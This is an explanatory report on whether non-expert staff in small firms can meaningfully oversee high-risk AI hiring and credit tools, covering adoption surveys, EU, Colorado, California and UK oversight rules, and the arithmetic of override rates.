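# Can non-expert staff in small firms meaningfully oversee high-risk AI decisions?

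## Who oversees AI decisions in a small firm, and what are they asked to do?

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks an AI system's output and has the power to change or reject it. It matters most for high-risk decisions, which seriously affect someone's job, credit, benefits or similar interests and carry extra legal duties. A large employer or a bank can assign the checking to specialists. In a small firm it tends to fall to whoever already handles the matter, such as an office manager who also does the hiring, a shop manager who arranges credit for customers, or a loan clerk. These are generalist staff, employees with no training in statistics or AI who handle such decisions alongside many other duties. They also cannot examine the model, so it is an open question whether they can do more than sign off on its output.

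### One vacancy, sixty applicants

An imaginary company with 20 employees sells and repairs heating equipment. It advertises for a customer service assistant, and 60 people apply. The company subscribes to a familiar type of AI hiring tool. The Council of Europe's *Key AI use cases* mentions CV screening, candidate scoring, predictive assessments and first interviews by chatbot or automated video among the uses of AI in recruitment.

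The office manager has time to interview six people. She opens the tool and finds the 60 names in order, each with a score out of 100. Some names have a few words of explanation beside them, such as "strong customer-facing experience" or "short time in last role". The top six scored between 84 and 91, and the next six between 79 and 83. The screen doesn't show whether a gap of two points means anything.

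The company that builds or sells the tool is the provider ("developer" in Colorado law). The heating firm, which uses the tool in its own decisions, is the deployer. The office manager is the overseer, the person assigned to check the system's output and able to change or reject it. Any score, rank, label or advice she sees before deciding is a recommendation, and an override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. A rank is not a yes or a no, but since the firm has six interview slots, the natural reading is that the tool recommends the first six names. If she drops the fourth-ranked applicant and invites the ninth, she has made two overrides, one for each person whose outcome she changed.

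Her screen does not show the training data, the past cases from which the model learned. Those might have been applicants to call centres or to law firms, last year or ten years ago. She also does not know what the model learned to predict. It could be who got an interview, who got the job or who was still in the job a year later, and each would produce a different list. She has no error rates, so she cannot say how often the tool puts a good candidate near the bottom or a poor one near the top. Her firm cannot supply them either, because it will see how the one person it hires works out but not how the other 59 applicants would have done. She also cannot see where groups such as women, older people or disabled people tend to land in the ranking. The provider may hold such figures, but they would describe its customers as a whole and not her vacancy.

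She can accept the tool's first six names, which takes a minute. She can reorder the list using what she knows about the job, such as that it involves calming customers whose boilers have failed. She can also read the files, but at five minutes each, all 60 would take five hours, and the firm bought the tool to avoid that work. Reading only the top 15 takes an hour and a quarter and can reveal an applicant whom the tool ranked too high, but not a suitable one it ranked 40th. Finally, she can stop using the tool, for this vacancy or for good. This is formally her strongest power, but she may need the agreement of the owner, who chose the tool and pays for it.

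### Errors in one file and errors across many

Suppose the office manager reads the file of the applicant ranked ninth. He spent three years on a hotel reception desk, but the tool gave him no credit for customer experience because his CV lists the job title in Portuguese. This is a case-level error, a mistake that a person can see in a single file, such as a wrong input or a missing fact. The office manager needs no statistics to spot it, and she may be better placed to do so than a data scientist because she knows what the job involves and can phone the applicant to ask.

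Suppose the tool also takes about four points off anyone with a career break, and most of the applicants with career breaks are women who stayed at home with young children. The deduction is hard to notice in any one file, because a score of 80 where 84 would have been fair could have many innocent explanations. In this vacancy, however, those four points are enough to keep the applicant from getting an interview. This is a pattern-level error, a mistake that shows only across many decisions. Bias against a group is the best-known example. Another is falling accuracy, since a model trained on data from an older labour market may slowly become less accurate without any single ranking looking odd. Reading files one after another is a poor way to find such errors, and 60 applicants are too few to measure them reliably. A diligent overseer can therefore catch case-level errors every week and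 still miss all the pattern-level ones.

### How many small firms use AI

The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* sorts firms by headcount, using the usual official cut-offs: a micro firm has up to 9 employees, a small firm 10 to 49, a medium firm 50 to 249 and a large firm 250 or more. "Small" is also used more loosely for any firm with fewer than 50 employees, including micro firms. The heating company is small by either definition.

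The newest official British figures by firm size come from a June 2026 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). It found that 28% of businesses with fewer than 10 employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. Among all businesses with 10 or more employees, the share was about 35%, up from about 12% in late 2023. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 firms with at least five staff, conducted for the UK's science and technology department, found that 16% of firms overall and 14% of micro firms used AI a year before the ONS survey. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers a second wave of 3,503 interviews, held between January and April 2026. The overall share had doubled to 32%, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate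 businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

Across the EU, business use of AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. For Ireland, the Central Statistics Office's *Artificial Intelligence* gives 2025 figures for each size class from small upwards. For Germany, *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) uses Eurostat data, which exclude firms with fewer than 10 people. In both countries, the gap between small and large firms is wider than the gap between micro and large firms in either British survey.

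| Country and date | Source | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2026 | ONS | 28% | – | – | 49% |
| UK, February to May 2025 | DSIT | 14% | – | 23% | 36% |
| Ireland, 2025 | CSO | – | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% |
| Germany, 2025 | *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* | – | 23.1% | – | 57.0% |

*Share of firms using AI, by size class. Dashes mark gaps in the headline results.*

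These numbers depend heavily on whom the survey asks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The ONS suggests that executives count any AI used anywhere in the business, while lower estimates reflect direct use by workers or particular departments. Samples with more large firms also produce higher figures.

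None of the headline results above shows how many small firms use AI to rank job applicants or score borrowers, although Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* treats human resources management or recruiting as a separate purpose in the 2021 data. The Irish release comes fairly close, with 7.8% of enterprises using AI for business administration, 4.7% for accounting or financial management and 6.2% for automating workflows or assisting in decisions, but none of those categories isolates hiring or lending. The Eurostat data behind the German figures cover only non-financial activities, so they exclude small lenders.

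Such uses are probably still uncommon in small firms. Among the AI users DSIT surveyed, 85% used it to work with language and generate text. In the ONS figures for June 2026, 12% of businesses with 10 or more employees used machine learning to process data, a category that probably includes conventional scoring tools. However, business surveys may undercount these uses. The ONS also found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that reported using it, and one explanation it offers is that people adopt tools on their own. For example, an office manager might get a hiring recommendation by pasting 60 CVs into a general chatbot and asking for the best six, even if her employer would report that it does not use AI.

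Managers say they want people to check AI results. In the 2025 British survey, 84% of AI-using businesses reported at least some human input or checking of AI outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported none. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms, 448 of which had between 5 and 19 employees, how important it was that a human critically review AI results. Even for standardised, clearly structured tasks, the average answer was 4.32 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was about 0.15 points higher for tasks that need professional judgement. These answers are statements of attitude or self-description, and nobody observed the checking. Most of the British answers probably concern generated text, such as a draft email, which the checker can see in full, whereas someone checking a score of 83 sees only the last step of the process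 that produced it.

### How a small firm differs from a large one

The most obvious difference between small and large firms is that small ones have no AI specialist or compliance department. Eurostat's *Use of EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026) lists a lack of relevant expertise among the difficulties of small and medium firms, along with complexity and cost, which favour large firms. Small firms also have less experience with software that analyses data to support decisions. In 2025, 11% of small EU firms used this kind of software, known as business intelligence software, compared with 69% of large ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*.

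When the ONS asked businesses what had held up their adoption of AI, those with 100 to 249 employees, not the smallest, were the most likely to cite a lack of expertise, at around 18%. A plausible reason is that medium-sized firms attempt projects that need more expertise than they have, whereas a firm of 20 signs up for a ready-made product. A firm can subscribe to a hiring tool and use it for a long time without noticing that it lacks the expertise to judge the tool's output.

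A small firm also has few AI decisions to oversee. A supermarket chain may fill thousands of similar posts in a year, while the heating company fills one or two. Its overseer gets little practice with the tool between vacancies and hardly any feedback on whether her overrides were right.

In a large company, a recruiter can make the choice, a manager can approve it, and a compliance team can check a sample of decisions afterwards. In the heating company, the office manager reads the recommendation, makes the decision, and is the only person who reviews it. No colleague is there to notice if she follows the tool too readily, or if her own prejudices lead her to move an applicant down the list on a hunch.

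Bargaining power is harder to document, so the case here rests more on reasoning than on data. A bank that buys a scoring model for a million customers can ask for test results, negotiate the contract and insist on changes. A firm that subscribes monthly to a hiring tool for two vacancies a year will mostly get the standard terms and screen. If it asks how the tool treats people with career breaks, the provider has little commercial reason to give more than a general answer, and the firm's main leverage is to cancel.

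Small size also has some advantages. The office manager will probably sit near the person she hires, so she has a clear idea of the job and a personal stake in getting it right. Small firms may also know better where AI enters their work, because the ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used it. But very small firms that adopt AI more often use it extensively: 17% of adopters with fewer than 10 employees reported doing so, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. The ONS treats these answers as early indications because the questions were new.

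### Where the evidence comes from

Hardly any research has observed someone like this office manager at work. Most studies of how people handle machine recommendations look at staff in larger firms or public agencies, or at online volunteers, all of whom differ from small-firm staff. Recruiters in a large company hire all year round and have colleagues to consult. Caseworkers in a welfare agency know the benefit rules and work under formal procedures. Online volunteers playing an employer or a lender have nothing at stake and no applicant to meet, though they may be the closest match to generalist staff in their unfamiliarity with the model.

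How well a study's finding applies to the heating company therefore depends on who the overseers were, how much they knew about the decision, and what kind of model they oversaw. An overseer can check a points-based score with five visible inputs line by line. If a language model instead writes a fluent paragraph about each applicant, she has more to read but may be able to verify less of it.

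## What does the law require of the person who checks?

The heating company's office manager would work under different rules in Munich, Denver, San Diego and Leeds. Some laws require a firm to put a capable person in charge of a high-risk tool. Others impose duties on a firm for automated decisions unless a person took a real part in them, so whether those duties apply depends on how well she checks. The EU has both kinds of law.

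### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, tools that assess a person's creditworthiness, and tools that public authorities use to decide on benefits. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. A tool that scores 60 applicants for a firm of 20 people profiles them, so it is high-risk regardless of the firm's size.

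Article 14 places the first duty on the provider, which must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
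- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so simple arrangements may be enough for a simple tool. The article requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that she resists it. A provider could plausibly argue that a warning on the screen is enough.

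Article 13 covers the instructions that come with the system, and it may help the office manager more than Article 14 does. The provider must state how accurate the system is and by what measure, describe the oversight measures and, where appropriate, report how the system performs for particular groups of people. Her screen shows none of this. From the instructions, she would at least learn whether anyone had checked how the tool treats older applicants.

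Article 26(2) requires the firm, as deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The act does not define these four terms. Authority presumably means that the owner must let the office manager reject the top-ranked applicant without resistance, and support presumably includes time to read the files. A recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law) adds that competence includes, in particular, an adequate level of AI literacy. The act's definition of AI literacy covers the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It does not mention statistics or the ability to examine a model. A generalist can therefore qualify on paper, but may still be unable to do what Article 14 describes.

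Under the rest of Article 26, the overseer's work goes beyond individual files. The firm must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. So an office manager who suspected that the tool marked applicants down for career breaks could not just correct her own shortlist and keep using the tool. The article doesn't require a dedicated post or a committee, because it leaves firms free to organise their own staff and resources.

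### What the EU changed in July 2026

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027. According to its recitals, the EU delayed them because the technical standards were late, several countries had not set up their authorities, and compliance was turning out to be more burdensome than expected.

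The amendment also softened Article 4, the general duty on AI literacy, which had applied to all providers and deployers of AI systems since February 2025. Firms originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. According to Recital 8 of the European Union regulation, a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and added a compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The Commission and the member states should now share the task by offering training and information.

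In practice, compliance with Article 4 now depends on what the employer did rather than on what the office manager knew. An employer who arranged an hour with the provider's tutorial could probably claim to have supported her AI literacy even if she learned nothing from it. But Article 4 covers all uses of AI, including drafting emails, while Article 26(2) is a separate duty for high-risk systems and still requires the *necessary* competence and training. A small firm that has read that the EU dropped the training requirement would therefore be wrong about its hiring tool, although only the softened Article 4 duty applies until December 2027.

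Almost all of the act's reliefs for small firms are for those that build AI. Small and medium-sized providers may use a simplified quality management system, which the original act allowed only for microenterprises. They can also file simpler technical documentation and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing new systems. The amendment extends several of these measures to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm. None of these measures helps a heating company that subscribes to someone else's product, and Article 26(2) applies regardless of firm size.

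The duty is the same for deployers of every size, and the only relief that reaches small ones is a lower cap on fines. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. With a turnover of €4 million, the heating company could be fined at most €120,000.

### When a human signature is not enough

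Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention. A firm may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must offer at least human intervention, a chance for people to give their point of view and a way to contest the result.

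Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the office manager clicks "accept" under six names, a person has taken part, at least physically. But under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A firm that routinely applies the machine's result cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve it.

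The Court of Justice of the EU went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA had supplied a score on a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it disclosed only the general method, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The Court rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter, perform or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

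The Court was partly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as deciding, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, while the bureau, which did have one, would not have to give it. A small firm that buys a hiring tool is in a similar position to the bank. The ruling concerned credit, but by the same logic a provider's ranking could count as the decision if customers like the heating company nearly always follow it. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It looked at what the recipient does with the score, so an overseer's habits can change the provider's legal position.

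A second ruling, of 27 February 2025, concerns what the firm has to explain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. The size of the contract made no difference. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor this right to an explanation has an exemption for small firms.

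### Colorado's review after the decision

Colorado's SB 26-189 puts the formal human check after the decision. It replaces a 2024 AI act that never took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and covers hiring, lending, insurance, housing, education, health care and public benefits.

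If an automated tool "materially influences" such a decision and the person loses out, that person can request a meaningful human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines this as review by an individual whom the deployer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That individual also:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
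- has training to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors that produced it.

This is far more concrete than Article 26(2). At the heating company, "primary evidence" means the CV and the application, so a reviewer who looks only at the score and the few words beside it has not done the review. The third condition concerns the reviewer's conduct, which goes beyond the AI Act's provision on being aware of automation bias. The fourth suits generalist staff because the reviewer needs an account of what went into the score and what mattered most, and the act expressly does not require the developer to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

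Developers have to supply the information needed for this in a form that a deployer can reasonably understand. It includes the tool's intended uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Unlike the AI Act, the Colorado statute does not list accuracy figures or results for particular groups among the required information. A developer would have to disclose that its tool handles career breaks poorly if it knew of the problem, but not if it had never tested for it.

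A deployer must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The act has no exemption based on headcount, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, confirms that the duties apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. A very small firm therefore cannot claim to be exempt because of its size, and can only argue that providing a particular review would not have been commercially reasonable.

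### The presumption that a score had influence

Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Much of the commentary describes the August and October drafts, whose wording differs from the adopted rules. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter (Staney, 2026), quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the outcome. An employer that deploys such a tool must then prove otherwise.

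The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, and had the time reasonably necessary to do so. Evidence of that person's authority to conduct such a review and expertise in the subject matter also counts, as does evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output. The relevant expertise is in the subject of the decision, which helps an office manager who knows what a customer service assistant does but has no technical knowledge of AI.

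In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still arises because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

The office manager falls between these two cases. She interviews six people and can document what she learned about them. She may never have opened the files of the other 54, in which case she rejected them on the score alone. The firm could hardly rebut the presumption for those 54 rejections, so it would have to explain the tool's role to each of those applicants within 30 days. If she read all 60 files, the law might no longer cover the tool, but the firm would lose the time saving it bought the tool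 for.

Once the tool is covered, according to Staney, the firm has 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review, and 45 days to complete that review. AI "may not assist" in the review, so the office manager could not have a chatbot summarise the file for her. The rules also call for an independent reviewer and give weight to the deployer's size. Since the statute has no size threshold, size most naturally counts in judging what is commercially reasonable. If independence means that the reviewer must be someone other than the person who made the first decision, the heating company may have only its owner to turn to.

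In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Under the October draft, the presumption arose when the tool's output was consistent with the outcome. The Chamber argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion independently looks the same as one who copied it. The objection is fair, and the adopted rules only partly address it. In the version that Staney quotes, seeing the score triggers the presumption, and a careful reviewer who agrees with the tool can overcome it with records of the review. But a decision that departs from the tool still counts in the employer's favour, which gives firms a reason to want some disagreements on file, whether or not they were correct.

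Another of the Chamber's complaints is weaker. Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override, and that the draft rule on human review went beyond it. But the statute's definition also requires primary evidence, access to information about the tool, and a reviewer who does not default to the tool's output. A rule that spelled out those requirements would do what the legislature asked for.

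### Will anyone enforce it?

No one can enforce the law for now. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued over the predecessor law in April 2026. A court order in that case has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, and Staney described the order as still in place on 3 December. The attorney general's rules had been adopted by that date but were not yet final. The law still takes effect on 1 January, so a firm that ignores it is taking a risk on the outcome of a case to which it is not a party.

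Even without the lawsuit, a small firm would face limited pressure. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties on notice and review, and rejected applicants gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a firm 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it is knowing or repeated. In a letter accompanying the October draft, quoted by Crenshaw, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of a full-time post.

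The act does, however, leave existing rights to sue for discrimination untouched. If a ranking leads to unlawful discrimination, a court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share. The act also voids any contract term that requires one of them to indemnify the other for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. This protects a firm that can't negotiate. If the standard terms of a monthly subscription shift the provider's share of the liability onto the heating company, that clause has no effect, at least where the company used the tool as intended. The deployer also can't defend itself on the ground that it used an automated tool.

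### When the tool is a general chatbot

Colorado's act probably covers an office manager who pastes 60 CVs into a general chatbot to help her pick interviewees. The act excludes chatbots that provide information in natural language, but only if no one intends them for use in a consequential decision and the provider's usage policy forbids such use. Because she intends to use the chatbot for such a decision, the exclusion seems not to apply. A developer must provide documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for such decisions. The firm could therefore have a deployer's duties but no documents from which a reviewer could learn the tool's limitations or the principal factors behind its ranking.

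The EU result could be harsher, because under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm that changes the intended purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. These include technical documentation, risk management and the design duties of Article 14. It is debatable whether typing a request into a chatbot changes its intended purpose or merely misuses it. A firm of 20 people would not want to be the test case, and it couldn't produce accuracy figures for someone else's language model anyway.

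### California and the United Kingdom

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but whether they apply depends largely on firm size. Zweifel-Keegan lists three thresholds, and a business is covered if it meets any one of them: annual revenue of roughly $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A heating company with 20 employees would normally be below all three.

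For businesses in scope, the regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business's recruiters meet all three requirements, it has no duties under these regulations for that tool. If they don't, the business generally has to offer people an opt-out or a human appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools that assess ability to do the job and work without unlawful discrimination. SB 947, a separate California measure of 2026, focuses on disciplining and dismissing workers, so it is less relevant to shortlisting.

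The UK inherited the GDPR and then rewrote Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling. A ranking of applicants is profiling, so this factor counts against the office manager's firm. The statute does not otherwise define meaningful involvement, but it lets ministers add detail by regulation.

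The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued more specific guidance on AI before the change. Under that guidance, reviewers should take an active part and not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. This is close to California's test, but it also expects reviewers to consider factors beyond those the system used.

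Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. The GDPR prohibits significant automated decisions by default, while the UK now generally permits them if the organisation informs people, lets them make representations and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A small British firm could therefore admit that its first sift is automatic and provide the safeguards, which may be more honest than presenting a quick glance at a ranked list as human involvement. The UK rules do not exempt firms based on headcount.

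### How the standards compare

All five sets of rules require the overseer to have authority to change the result. They differ more on what the overseer has to know and do. Neither the AI Act nor Colorado's statute requires the overseer to pass an exam, complete a minimum number of training hours or reach a set level of accuracy.

| Law | Applies from | What competence means | Does firm size matter? |
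|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Necessary competence, training, authority and support; able to understand limits, interpret output and stay aware of automation bias | Not for the duty; smaller firms have a lower ceiling on fines |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision after considering all relevant data, according to regulators' guidelines | No |
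| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Training, primary evidence, no defaulting to the output, enough information about the tool's limits and main factors | No exemption; the rules give size some weight |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other information, can change the decision | Yes, many small firms are out of scope |
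| UK GDPR as amended in 2025 | February 2026 | Meaningful involvement; under the regulator's earlier guidance, active weighing by someone competent to disagree | No |

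## What does an override rate tell us about the quality of oversight?

Colorado's rules give firms a reason to count their overrides. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wanted reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The override rate is the share of recommendations that the overseer departs from. If it is zero, she may well be rubber-stamping, but it is much harder to tell from the rate whether her disagreements are sound.

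Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of automated medication alerts, according to a systematic review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). The usual explanation is that the alerts are poor and tired doctors dismiss them. *Learning from Disagreement* instead treats each override as a considered judgement by someone who knows the patient. The figures fit both explanations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates alongside reviews of actual cases, and warns that a high rate is not necessarily a good sign.

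### The arithmetic of overriding

Take a tool that makes yes/no recommendations, such as interview or no interview, and suppose for now that each one is either right or wrong. Three quantities settle the result:

- *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong;
- *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer overrides;
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that she overrides.

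Override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Final error rate = *e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first formula adds the overseer's correct overrides to her mistaken ones. The second adds the wrong recommendations she accepts to the right ones she overrides. If the tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong, a firm that accepts them all makes 100 errors. Three hypothetical overseers change that number as follows.

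| Overseer | *h* | *f* | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | All overrides | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly skilled | 40% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 85 | 105 |
| Random | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5 | 76.5 | 85 | 168 |
| Selective | 40% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 58 | 78 |

The fairly skilled overseer and the random one have the same override rate, 8.5%, but the random one leaves the firm with 63 more errors. The selective overseer is the only one of the three who reduces errors, but an auditor who ranked them by override rate would put her last because hers is the lowest.

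Oversight reduces errors only if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones, which means *e* × *h* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. Rearranged, *h*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, (1 − *e*)/*e* is 9, so the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The fairly skilled overseer's ratio is 8, so the firm would have made five fewer errors without her. Yet she catches 40% of the tool's errors and 47% of her overrides are correct, which would probably feel like competent work.

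The relevant comparison is between outcomes with an overseer and outcomes without one. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human to a decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they point out that overseers can introduce their own inaccuracies and biases.

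An override rate is informative at the extremes. If it is zero, the final decisions are the tool's. If it is more than twice the tool's error rate, *e*, overriding must add more errors than it removes, because correct overrides can't exceed the number of wrong recommendations, so more than half of the overrides must be mistaken. For a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, this applies to any rate above 20%. Between the extremes, the same rate can produce very different results. If 100 recommendations are wrong, 85 overrides could leave anywhere from 15 errors, if all the overrides were correct, to 185, if none were. The office manager's screen doesn't show *e*, so she couldn't tell whether the override rate was more than twice *e*.

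### Why a better model is harder to correct

If the provider improves the tool until only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, the required ratio rises from 9 to 49. The selective overseer, whose ratio is 20, now makes about 28 overrides per 1,000 recommendations, of which 8 are correct and about 20 are mistaken. The firm ends up with about 32 errors instead of the 20 it would have had without her, even though she works exactly as she did when she prevented a net 22 errors. If she still catches 40% of the wrong recommendations, she must mistakenly override no more than 8 of the 980 right ones to avoid adding errors overall.

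The firm is still better off with the improved tool, with 32 errors instead of 78. But accuracy is no longer a reason to have her override it. The calculation also depends on *h* and *f* staying the same when the model changes, which is doubtful. If the provider fixed the obvious errors first, the remaining ones would be harder to spot and *h* would fall.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment using 122 test questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Participants who received one form of AI assistance adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. That makes *f* 23% and *h* 39%, a ratio of 1.7. This ratio would be enough for yes/no recommendations from a model that is wrong more often than right, but it is far below 9.

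These questions also had more than two possible answers, and participants who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The formulas above overstate an overseer's performance in such cases, because she can replace one wrong answer with another. For example, an office manager who drops an unsuitable applicant from the shortlist may give the place to someone equally unsuitable.

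As models improve, it becomes harder for human reviewers to do better than simply accepting every answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI answers, intended to set more rigorous baselines for oversight methods. Its findings also suggest that it is difficult to help people judge answers when they know the system is usually, but not always, correct.

### Ability and willingness to object

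The fairly skilled overseer might fail because she is poor at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or because she is too quick to object. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight by treating an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal the overseer must detect. In their terms, *sensitivity* is how well she can detect errors, and *response bias* is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives.

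*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same theory for checking AI-assisted work and gives the standard measure of sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower shares become negative. For the fairly skilled overseer, *z*(40%) is −0.25 and *z*(5%) is −1.64, which gives a *d′* of 1.39. The random overseer's *d′* is zero because she objects to right and wrong recommendations equally often. A second measure, the criterion, is minus half the sum of the two *z* values. It rises as the overseer demands more evidence before objecting.

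The table holds sensitivity fixed and varies only the willingness to object, for the fairly skilled overseer and the tool that is wrong 10% of the time. It uses the theory's simplest version, in which the evidence for right and wrong recommendations follows two bell curves of equal width.

| Her attitude | *h* | *f* | Overrides per 1,000 | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicious | 54% | 10% | 144 | 136 |
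| As before | 40% | 5% | 85 | 105 |
| More reluctant | 19% | 1% | 29 | 91 |

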